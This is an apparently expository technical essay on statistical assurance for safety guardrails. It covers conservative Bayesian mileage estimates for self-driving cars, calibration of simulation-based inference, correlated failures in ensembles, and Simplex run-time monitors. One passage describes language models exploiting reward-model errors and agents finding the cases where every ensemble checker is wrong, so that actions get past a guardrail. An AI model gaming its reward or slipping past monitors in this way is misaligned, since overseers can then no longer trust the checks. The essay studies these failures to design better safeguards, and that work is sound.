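Kalra and Paddock made the best-known estimate of the necessary testing in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation. They found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of fatalities and injuries. This would take existing test fleets decades or even centuries, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

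The RAND method requires 275 million fatality-free miles to claim with 95 percent confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. It uses no prior, and its 95 percent means that a more dangerous car would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing those miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues compare this with CBI for a car whose developers aimed to make it a hundred times safer than human drivers. CBI requires 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the developers succeeded, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent confident.

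The formula requires fewer miles when prior confidence is higher, because the miles then have to raise the odds by less. Going from 90 to 95 percent confidence means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2. Starting from 10 percent, the factor is 171. With a prior confidence of 50 percent, CBI requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND, and with 95 percent it requires none.

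*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) rightly concludes that CBI could reduce testing to a feasible level when confidence is already relatively high. But someone has to justify 90 percent confidence in a rate of one fatality per 9 billion miles before the car has been on a public road. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding support for such strong beliefs requires further investigation. The method is easier to use for less demanding targets. If a farm vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles and its development goal is one per 10,000, 90 percent prior confidence that it meets the goal reduces the necessary driving from about 3,000 miles to fewer than 1,000.

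Fatalities during testing change the comparison completely. The table shows the miles needed for 95 percent confidence.

| Evidence and claimed rate per mile | Classical method | Uniform prior | CBI with t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatalities, at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 275 million | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 fatality, at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 fatalities, at most 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

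The classical figures in the last two rows are the distances over which a car at the claimed rate would be expected to cause 1 and 43 fatalities, so they are not strictly comparable with the CBI figures. Comparing CBI with the uniform prior is fairer, and CBI requires 3 to 12 times as many miles as the uniform prior does.

This pessimism comes from Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the fatality rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is perfect. Without fatalities, this limit has no effect. After a fatality, the worst prior moves the 90 percent weight for good cars from e down to 10⁻¹⁵, since a fatality is the strongest evidence against an almost perfect car. Lowering the limit by another factor of ten would add about 560 million miles to the 3.88 billion, and if the limit were zero, no distance would be enough.

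### No prior is worst for every question

The worst-case prior depends on the safety claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues list reusing one worst-case prior for every claim among the fallacies in attempts at conservatism. Using the wrong prior can only make the result more optimistic, because no prior gives a worse result for a claim than that claim's own worst-case prior.

Suppose the car in the example has driven only 100,000 failure-free miles. An assessor might want to know how confident to be that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶, or might want the expected failure rate, which is closer to what a guardrail compares with its threshold. In both cases the worst prior puts a weight of 0.9 on e. It puts the remaining 0.1 just above 10⁻⁶ for the confidence question and at about 10⁻⁵ for the expected rate.

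| Question | Prior that is worst for confidence | Prior that is worst for the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶ | 90.8% (correct) | 96.2% |
| Expected failure rate per mile | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ (correct) |

An assessor who requires 95 percent confidence and uses the wrong prior would approve a car that should fail. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per mile is more dangerous than one of 10⁻⁶, but it is easier to rule out. A car with the higher rate would probably have failed within 100,000 miles, so the clean record is strong evidence against that rate. For the expected failure rate, the worst prior therefore uses a rate high enough to raise the average but low enough to remain plausible given the clean record.

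A third question is whether the system will get through its next m uses without failing. Salako and Muhammad solve this for an assessor who gives probabilities for any number of ranges. The worst prior again puts all the probability of each range at a single point. Most of these points lie at the ends of their ranges, and the others are found by solving an equation that depends on the observed record and on m.

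Their results also show how much more testing is needed when the prior is only partly specified. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 uses without a failure are enough for 99 percent confidence in the next 46 uses, 90 percent in the next 500, or 82 percent in the next 1,000. An assessor could instead adopt only the uniform prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The same three claims then require 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 uses without a failure. About nine-tenths of this testing is needed only because the assessor has not vouched for the uniform prior's exact shape. As the assessor divides the range more finely, the worst-case answer approaches that of the uniform prior.

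Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute". It depends on the claim, the data, the stated beliefs and the statistical model.

### Leaving out detail can make a result less cautious

The dependence on data causes trouble when records are incomplete. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that allows or vetoes the manoeuvres a car's driving software proposes, much like a guardrail. The monitor can fail by vetoing a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one, and a log may record that it failed but not which kind of failure occurred.

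The assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and needs 95 percent confidence in a weaker bound. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, it doesn't matter whether the log shows the type of failure. If the monitor makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions and the log doesn't show its type, then under the worst-case analysis roughly another 10 billion correct decisions restore the lost confidence.

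If the log does contain a failure of that type, the result depends on what the assessor has ruled out. An assessor who assumes only that the total failure probability is above zero allows that a good monitor may never make that type of mistake. Under the worst prior, one such mistake then eliminates every good monitor, and confidence stays at zero forever. If the assessor instead gives each type of failure a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵, confidence can recover, but only after about 10 trillion further correct decisions.

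Each analysis finds the worst case only among priors that use the same data and the same model, so the one with less information can still be more lenient, here by a factor of at least a thousand. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the worst case for each possible combination of failure types and use the lowest confidence, which is zero for the assessor who set no minimum for each type.

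### Independent and representative miles

These figures contain no inference error, because the formulas give the exact minimum over infinitely many priors. The confidence is therefore guaranteed if the partial prior is justified and the model of the miles is right. The model assumes that all miles are equally risky, that a failure in one mile does not change the chance of a failure in another, and that the test miles are representative of later driving.

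Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is not quite sure that the outcomes of different miles are independent. In their model, a failure in one mile can change the probability of a failure in the next. In the extreme case, every mile has the same outcome as the first. A dangerous car could then drive any distance with no recorded failure, perhaps because all the test routes were easy or because the test equipment missed its failures.

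The next table applies this to the earlier example, with t = 0.9, e = 10⁻⁷ and p = 10⁻⁶. In the right-hand column, the assessor's prior probability that failures cluster is 1 percent.

| Failure-free miles | Minimum confidence, miles certainly independent | Minimum confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 4.5 million | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20 million | Above 99.9% | 92.4% |
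| 50 million | Above 99.9% | 38% |

With even this small doubt, good results eventually lower confidence. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, a car should have had about five failures in 50 million miles, so a perfect record begins to look unlikely, and clustered failures explain it better. If the 90 percent belief is instead that the software has no faults, confidence levels off at about 98.9 percent instead of declining. That belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but hardly for a car that relies on machine learning.

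A few isolated failures can help a safety claim, because they are evidence that failures do not cluster. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then grow towards 100 percent with enough further driving. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, even when the assessor has a complete prior for the failure rate.

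The conditions in which the cars are tested matter as much as the distance they drive. In an online discussion of the RAND report, Peter Bishop noted that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which are much higher than fatality rates. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

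Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that moves to a new city or receives new software. The assessor also states a probability that the failure rate after the change is no higher than before. Suppose the car has already driven the 69 million miles that justify the claim in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, the car needs no more testing there. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the car needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million.

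The last figure is more than the first city required from scratch, because the assessor had a direct belief that the car met its goal in the first city but has only the weaker belief that it is no worse in the second. A very long record in the first city can also weaken the safety claim for the second, because it raises the probability that the car is nearly perfect in the first city and too dangerous elsewhere.

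Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar calculation to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 80 percent confidence that the car meets its goal in each season, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They support the 90 percent figure by noting that adverse conditions make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones. They leave to future work a method for deriving the confidence from such data.

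## Repeating the inference and reading the disagreement between runs

Many scientific models are far more complex than the one-number model of a self-driving car. They are simulators, programs that imitate a process such as an epidemic or a collision of two black holes. Each setting of a simulator's parameters is a theory. The simulator can generate data under any of these theories, but usually nobody can calculate how probable a given observation is under each one. In *simulation-based inference*, researchers run the simulator many times and typically train a neural network on the results to approximate the posterior.

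Training starts from random weights, so repeating it produces a different network and a slightly different posterior. Researchers call a group of such networks an *ensemble*. Averaging the posteriors can cancel some errors, and disagreement between them can reveal others. Neither helps if all the networks make the same mistake.

### Expected coverage

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021), Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues tested whether such posteriors are overconfident. Their measure, *expected coverage*, takes four steps:

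1. Draw a theory from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Compute the approximate posterior from those data, and find the smallest region that holds 95 percent of its weight.
3. Check whether the region contains the theory that produced the data.
4. Repeat this many times and record how often it does.

With the exact posterior, the region contains the right theory 95 percent of the time. A lower figure means the approximation is overconfident and rules out true theories too often. Hermans and colleagues call a method *conservative* at this level if its coverage is at least 95 percent. Their argument, which also applies to a guardrail, is that scientists should prefer conservative errors, because wrongly excluding a plausible value can send research in the wrong direction, while failing to exclude an implausible one does much less harm.

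The study used seven simulators, with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations for training. For methods that produce a reusable network, the researchers trained five networks for each number of simulations and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulated data sets. Other methods fit a posterior to a single observation, so the researchers repeated the whole inference for 300 observations. This took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for a reusable network.

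Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, especially with few simulations. More simulations did not guarantee conservative results. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) reports the same overconfidence in a model of moving agents, where coverage was generally too low for networks trained on either 3,000 or 30,000 simulations.

Averaging the posteriors of five networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network, and larger ensembles raised it further. But some ensembles remained overconfident. *Bagging*, which trains each network on a different random resample of the simulations, did not always raise coverage. Hermans and colleagues suspect this is because each network learns from fewer distinct simulations.

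Expected coverage is a useful test, but an unsafe method can pass it. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass. So would a method with 96 percent coverage on 99 percent of data sets and none on the rest, since its overall coverage would be 95.04 percent. The choice of region also matters. In the three-theory example, even with exact inference, a correct 95 percent region contains only theories 1 and 2 and leaves out the dangerous theory.

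A designer could apply the same test to an approximate plausible set by checking how often the set contains the theory that generated the data. This would directly test the condition the harm bound depends on. However, the test draws theories from the prior, so a theory with a prior probability of one in a million would hardly ever be drawn.

### Training for caution

Delaunoy developed two ways to make the networks themselves less confident. Both appear in his thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024).

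The first, *balancing*, applies to a method that trains a classifier to recognise whether a theory and a data set belong together. Half the training examples are matching pairs and half are random pairs. If the classifier gives a probability d of a match, the approximate posterior is the prior times d / (1 − d). The classifier is balanced if its average outputs on matching pairs and on random pairs add up to 1. The ideal classifier has this property, so Delaunoy penalises departures from it during training.

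He proves that a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the ideal one. On matching pairs, for example, the ratio of the ideal output to the balanced output averages at least 1. The proof does not rule out overconfidence about a particular pair. In his experiments, balanced methods were conservative on most problems but gave less informative posteriors when simulations were scarce. On Two Moons, a problem whose posterior has two separate crescents, every method he tried stayed overconfident.

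Delaunoy's other approach uses *Bayesian neural networks*, which average the predictions of many networks according to how plausible their weights are. He chose the prior over weights so that, before training, the average prediction roughly equals the simulator's prior, which has perfect coverage. Even with about ten simulations, the posteriors were conservative or only slightly overconfident. But the method can need several orders of magnitude more simulations than a standard network to produce equally informative posteriors.

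This trade-off may be worthwhile when simulations take a lot of computing time. Delaunoy tested the approach on a cosmology problem for which 44,100 simulations had taken over 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. He used 1,800 of them for training and 200 for testing. A single network could be overconfident when it had little training data, while the Bayesian network was conservative. But he had to reduce the prior's influence to get useful predictions.

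### One observation at a time

A guardrail has to judge a particular action, and good average coverage does not ensure that this judgement is right. Delaunoy doubts that a guarantee for a single observation is realistic. Of the methods he discusses, only *conformal prediction* has a guarantee that holds with a finite number of simulations. It uses simulations held back from training to decide how large the regions must be. But this guarantee is also an average over observations. Delaunoy cites a 2012 result by Vladimir Vovk that, in rich data spaces, no useful guarantee for each observation is possible without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

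Some methods try to adjust the regions for particular observations. *CP4SBI* (2025), for example, sets aside 2,000 of 10,000 simulations for local calibration. Delaunoy objects that most such methods need another machine-learning model to make the adjustment, and that this model is also an approximation.

He also points out that coverage can depend on how researchers parameterize the model. Suppose the posterior for θ is a standard normal distribution. The smallest 95 percent region runs from −1.95 to 1.95, which corresponds to values of exp(θ) between 0.14 and 7.02. If exp(θ) is the parameter instead, the smallest region runs from 0.03 to 5.23, so a posterior that is conservative on one scale can be overconfident on another.

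Passing a calibration test doesn't show that an approximation is better than one that fails. In Delaunoy's example of a falling feather, a standard test rejected three of four approximate posteriors at the 1 percent level, but one of the three was closer to the true posterior, in average KL divergence, than the one that passed. He suggests that when an approximate method excludes a theory, scientists should regard the theory as improbable rather than refuted and remain willing to reconsider it.

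### What disagreement proves

Unlike expected coverage, disagreement between runs can be calculated for a single real observation. There is only one exact posterior, so two different answers cannot both be right. Total variation distance makes this precise. The distance between two runs is at most the sum of their distances from the exact posterior P:

TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ TV(q₁, P) + TV(P, q₂)

If two runs are 0.2 apart, at least one of them is at least 0.1 away from P. We can prove this without knowing P, but the proof doesn't show which run is wrong.

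*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni, 2025) measures disagreement with the KL divergence between each pair of networks. KL divergence does not obey the inequality above, so these figures are a practical warning sign, not a strict lower bound on the error. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni found that disagreement first falls as the number of training simulations grows, then levels off because random differences in training remain.

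Alvey and colleagues also used disagreement between networks to detect misspecification. They trained five networks to estimate a constant level from ten noisy measurements. On data like the training data, the largest KL divergence between any two networks was about 0.07, which corresponds to estimates about 0.37 standard deviations apart. When they added a bump that the simulator could not produce, the networks' answers spread much further apart.

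This warning works because neural networks behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper about a software package for such networks, explains that they can then return something that is not the posterior of any model. A converged MCMC run would still return the correct posterior for the wrong model. Several such runs would agree, so better inference can remove the warning without fixing the misspecification.

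Agreement is much weaker evidence, because all the runs may share an error. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate the two kinds of error with an identity. If q̄ is the average of K runs, then

average of KL(P ‖ qₖ) over the runs = KL(P ‖ q̄) + averaging gain

The averaging gain is the error that averaging removes. It is zero if the runs agree and positive if they disagree, and researchers can estimate it without knowing P. The other term, KL(P ‖ q̄), is the error that remains after averaging. If ten runs all omit theory 3 from the earlier example, the averaging gain is zero and the remaining error is infinite.

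Hülskamp and colleagues studied networks trained on millions of artificial tables to make Bayesian predictions for new tables. Far more training data reduced the error due to limited data 30- to 50-fold. But beyond a certain point, the share of cases in which two networks gave different answers fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent for one type of network and from 6.7 to 3.7 percent for another. The remaining disagreements were concentrated in a small share of cases, plausibly those that were rare in training. This is a safety concern because serious harms are often rare too.

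### Average, maximum, vote or spread

A guardrail that runs the inference several times has to combine the results into one decision. Suppose it makes ten runs for the action in the three-theory example. A run that finds theory 3 returns an average harm probability of 0.0087, which is above the threshold of 0.005, and a run that misses it returns 0.0027, which is below. Each run independently has a 50 percent chance of missing theory 3. For comparison, suppose that a run on a harmless action usually returns 0.0027 but has a 5 percent chance of wrongly returning 0.0087.

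| Rule | Chance of allowing the dangerous action | Chance of rejecting the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single run | 50% | 5% |
| Average the ten estimates | 17% | 0.1% |
| Use the highest estimate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Reject if at least six runs exceed the threshold | 62% | Below 0.001% |
| Reject if the runs disagree, otherwise use their common estimate | 0.1% | 40% |

Averaging works well when estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. In this example, four runs must find theory 3 before the average exceeds the threshold. Voting protects well against a few false alarms, but it works poorly when most runs miss a danger, and here it does worse than a single run. Taking the highest estimate protects against a danger as long as at least one run finds it, but it also lets one faulty run block a good action.

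Rejecting an action when runs disagree gives the same results here as using the highest estimate, but the two rules can differ. If one run's estimate is 0.0001 and another's is 0.004, both are below the threshold, so using the highest estimate allows the action. A limit on the spread between runs can still reject it, provided the designer has chosen a safe default for when the spread exceeds that limit.

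A guardrail can also average the posteriors before it builds a plausible set. If only one run in ten finds theory 3 and gives it the correct weight of 0.01, the theory's weight in the average is 0.001. A plausible set with α = 0.005 then leaves it out, although the set from that single run would include it. Dividing α by ten keeps the theory in, because an average of ten runs never gives a theory less than a tenth of its highest weight in any run. The harm bound then holds if at least one run gives the true theory its full weight. This condition is easier to satisfy than accuracy in every run, but someone still has to justify it.

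### When every run misses the same theory

The highest estimate fails only if all ten runs miss the danger. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a shared cause that makes every run miss it, such as a flaw in the common training data. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.051

This is about 50 times higher, and no number of extra runs can bring it below 0.05.

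Runs can also fail together without a single shared cause, because some dangers are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all dangers are hard and half are easy, and each run misses a hard one 90 percent of the time and an easy one 10 percent of the time, independently of the other runs. Each run then misses 50 percent of dangers overall, but the probability that ten runs all miss a randomly chosen danger is 0.17. The dangers that all ten miss are almost always hard ones.

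| Number of runs | All miss, independent | All miss, 5% chance of a shared cause | All miss, some dangers harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

These figures also determine how reassuring agreement should be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance before the runs that an action is dangerous, and that runs never raise false alarms. If ten independent runs find nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 0.01 percent. With the possible shared cause, it falls only to 0.56 percent, and even infinitely many runs would leave it at 0.55 percent. Agreement is still useful, but after about ten runs almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

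### Evidence on independent failure

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. The method helps most if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately.

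Each program was very reliable, but in 1,255 of a million tests more than one program failed on the same input, about ten times as often as independent failures would have produced. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes. Other programs contained different mistakes but failed on the same unusual inputs, much as in the calculation with hard and easy dangers.

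Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment tested one claim, that failures are statistically independent. Rejecting that claim shows that multiplying the versions' failure rates exaggerates the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless.

Researchers found a similar pattern in *reward models*, networks that predict how people would rate a language model's answers and are used to train it. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ways of combining several reward models, such as using the lowest score, greatly reduced this exploitation. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduced but did not eliminate it, because the reward models in an ensemble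 sometimes all made the same kind of error. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in later fine-tuning.

Training a system against an ensemble tests the ensemble harder than random errors would, because a system that learns to score well will tend to find the cases in which all the members are wrong. For the same reason, the rate of joint misses may be much lower on ordinary actions than on the actions an agent gets past a guardrail.

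More recent measurements suggest that language models would not be very independent checkers either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both get wrong. On one set of benchmark questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if each had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The correlation was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

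The same issue has returned in software. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program because language models have made code inexpensive to produce. If one model writes every version, its coding patterns and interpretation of the specification are likely shared causes of error.

### Making the runs differ

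The useful kind of variation depends on the error it is meant to expose:

- **Starting points** help if training or sampling can settle on different answers. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averaging separately trained networks gave most of the available improvement, while sampling variations around one trained network added little.
- **Training data** can remove accidents of a particular sample, but all the samples may come from the same flawed simulator.
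- **Algorithms** can fail in different ways on the same data. In an Ebola model, *Generative Modeling* (2025) compares two kinds of network trained on the same simulations. The coverage of their 90 percent intervals differed by 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the parameter.
- **Priors and simulators** have to vary if the model itself may be wrong. The runs then aim at different posteriors, so disagreement no longer proves an inference error. It may show that the conclusion depends on an assumption.

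None of these changes guarantees independence. Two algorithms can both have trouble with a posterior that has separate peaks, as every method did on Two Moons. Two simulators written by different teams can omit the same effect because nobody knew about it.

Measuring diversity directly is also difficult. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests a diversity score computed with text-compression software. More diverse models tended to fail together less often, but the association was weak. In one version of the analysis, it was −0.148 with one compression program and −0.052 with another, and the uncertainty range for the second figure included zero. A score this sensitive to the choice of software could not support a claim that joint failures are rare.

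A more direct approach is to plant known dangers and count how often all the runs miss the same one. This measures the rate of joint misses without assuming independence. If about 3,000 randomly chosen test cases produce no joint miss, we can be 95 percent confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.001. Showing a rate below one in a billion at the same confidence would take about 3 billion cases. For this reason, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures where reliability must be extremely high.

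Even the smaller test is valid only for dangers like those the testers planted. They can plant only dangers they have thought of, and the runs are most likely to all miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

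## Rejecting a doubtful inference and switching to a safe default

A guardrail can reject a doubtful posterior, which is called *abstention*, and switch to a default behaviour, called the *fallback*. Engineers in aviation and robotics have used this approach for decades under the name *run-time assurance*. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. Engineers first used it to try out new control software on safety-critical equipment.

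*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to predict that the aircraft would soon be unable to avoid the ground, and had no model of what was wrong with the pilot.

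### The monitor and the recoverable region

Simplex pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A monitor watches the system and gives control to the simple controller when danger is near. Ancel (2022), writing about small drones, adds that the monitor should be independent of what it watches, and simpler and less likely to fail than it. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the capable controller, which can be a neural network or a person, and they can replace it without repeating the proof.

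The monitor has to act before the accident becomes unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 75 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a crash. The *recoverable region* contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, which in this example are those where the car has room to stop.

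Before the capable controller's next command runs, the monitor predicts the state that command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback. The fallback never takes the system out of the recoverable region, so a system that starts there stays there, however bad the capable controller's commands are.

Engineers can calculate the region in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from each predicted state, as Auto GCAS does. Calculating it in advance usually gives a region smaller than the real one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that this limits how much freedom the capable controller gets. A loose proof therefore makes the system less useful.

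### Tests on a pendulum, a rover and a fighter jet

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around neural networks. One balances a pole upright on a rotating arm. Its fallback is a standard linear controller, and an ellipsoid approximates the combinations of angles and speeds from which the fallback can recover. The monitor computes an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control only when it drops below 0.1, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback restored its balance.

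The other system is a rover that drives along a 20-metre corridor. Its monitor uses laser distance measurements to limit the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as obstacles get closer, and to order a stop when they are very close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the monitor limited the speed and the rover still finished the course.

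Nesti and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. To save time, the pendulum's monitor checks the current state instead of the predicted one, so a single very bad command could in theory push the pole beyond recovery, though this never happened in their experiments. They also found no unrecoverable states when they tested points on the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, but they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. For the rover, they set small safety distances at the sides because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

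Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The untrusted component was a test pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. As the aircraft approached a limit, the system gradually mixed the pilot's commands with those for a fallback maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. The system completed all 14 test scenarios, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The real actuators were more complicated than the model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind.

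Even if these 14 scenarios had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 19 percent. The case for such a system rests mainly on the proof, and the tests help show whether the model behind the proof is close enough to reality.

### Replacing the controller with a posterior

The same scheme can protect against a bad inference.

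| Part | F-16 with Auto GCAS | Guardrail with an approximate posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | Pilot | Algorithm that computes q |
| Monitor | Predicts the path of a pull-up | Looks for signs that q is wrong |
| Switching rule | Pull up if that path comes too close to the ground | Reject q if a warning sign crosses a threshold |
| Recoverable region | States from which a pull-up clears the ground | Situations in which the fallback is still safe |
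| Fallback | Roll level and pull up | Block the action or use a trusted policy |

A theorem shows what the scheme needs. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove that their design for self-driving cars always chooses a safe action under three assumptions:

1. Every action that the monitor approves is safe.
2. A safe fallback action is always available, and it leads to a state in which another one is available.
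3. The car stays within the conditions for which engineers established the other two assumptions.

The proof takes a few lines, because the car's action is always either one that the monitor approved or the fallback.

For an approximate posterior, the first assumption is the problem. Auto GCAS can check whether a pull-up would clear the ground because it has measurements of the aircraft's motion and a map of the terrain. A monitor for q usually cannot measure how far q is from P, so it relies on indirect warning signs, and their absence does not prove that q is accurate.

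For small models, a monitor built on a tool such as GuBPI could satisfy the first assumption more closely. The guardrail would accept an action only if the tool proved, before a deadline, that the exact posterior probability of harm was below the threshold. The system could still use a fast approximation to choose which actions to check. Errors in q would then lead only to delays and missed opportunities, although the exact posterior average can itself underestimate the probability of harm.

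Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer return the violated constraints and request a new proposal before overriding the driving software. A guardrail could similarly request a longer sampling run. This would save some good actions, but every retry gives a bad inference another chance to pass. If the monitor misses 10 percent of bad inferences, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten bad attempts gets through is 65 percent.

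### Importance ratios with a heavy tail

One warning sign comes from comparing the posterior P with its approximation q. For each theory drawn from q, a computer divides prior times likelihood by the weight q gives the theory. These ratios are all equal if q matches P, but if q gives some theories far too little weight, the few draws that land on them have enormous ratios.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails, to the largest ratios. The curve's estimated shape, k̂ ("k-hat"), measures how heavy the tail is. The ratios have finite variance if the true shape is below 0.5. Reweighting the draws by smoothed ratios still gives useful estimates when k̂ is up to about 0.7. Above that, the estimates become unreliable, and the paper recommends that software warn the user.

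The threshold is stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the current rule for S draws:

accept if k̂ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

With 100 draws the threshold is 0.5, with 1,000 it is 0.67, and above about 2,200 it stays at 0.7.

*Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) uses the method to detect bad inferences among a neural network's posterior estimates for several data sets. For one data set, the ratios could correct a slight bias. For two others, k̂ showed that the estimate was too far from the true posterior to correct. Another had a k̂ of 0.76, but according to the paper, reweighting would probably still work with enough draws. A guardrail that enforced the 0.7 threshold would reject this probably usable estimate.

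Such rejections may become common in large models. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that k̂ tends to rise with the number of dimensions, and that an approximation with a high k̂ may still be useful.

A low k̂ can also be badly misleading. k̂ failed to detect the second peak in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, and it can also fail to detect theory 3 if no draw from q includes it. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* also recommends computing k̂ after multiplying each ratio by the quantity of interest, which for a guardrail is the harm probability. This makes the check more sensitive to dangerous theories, provided q produces at least a few of them.

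### Unfamiliar data and failed calibration

The ratios require a likelihood, which many simulators cannot provide, so neural networks that learn from simulations need another kind of check. *BayesFlow 2* compares the real data with the training data. The network condenses each data set into a few summary numbers, and a standard outlier test shows whether the real data's summary is typical of the simulated ones. If it is not, the guardrail can reject the inference.

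This check cannot detect a difference that the summary leaves out. The posterior can also be inaccurate for familiar data, because the network may have learned that region badly. If theory 3 predicts the same ordinary observations as theory 1, the data will look familiar whichever of them is true.

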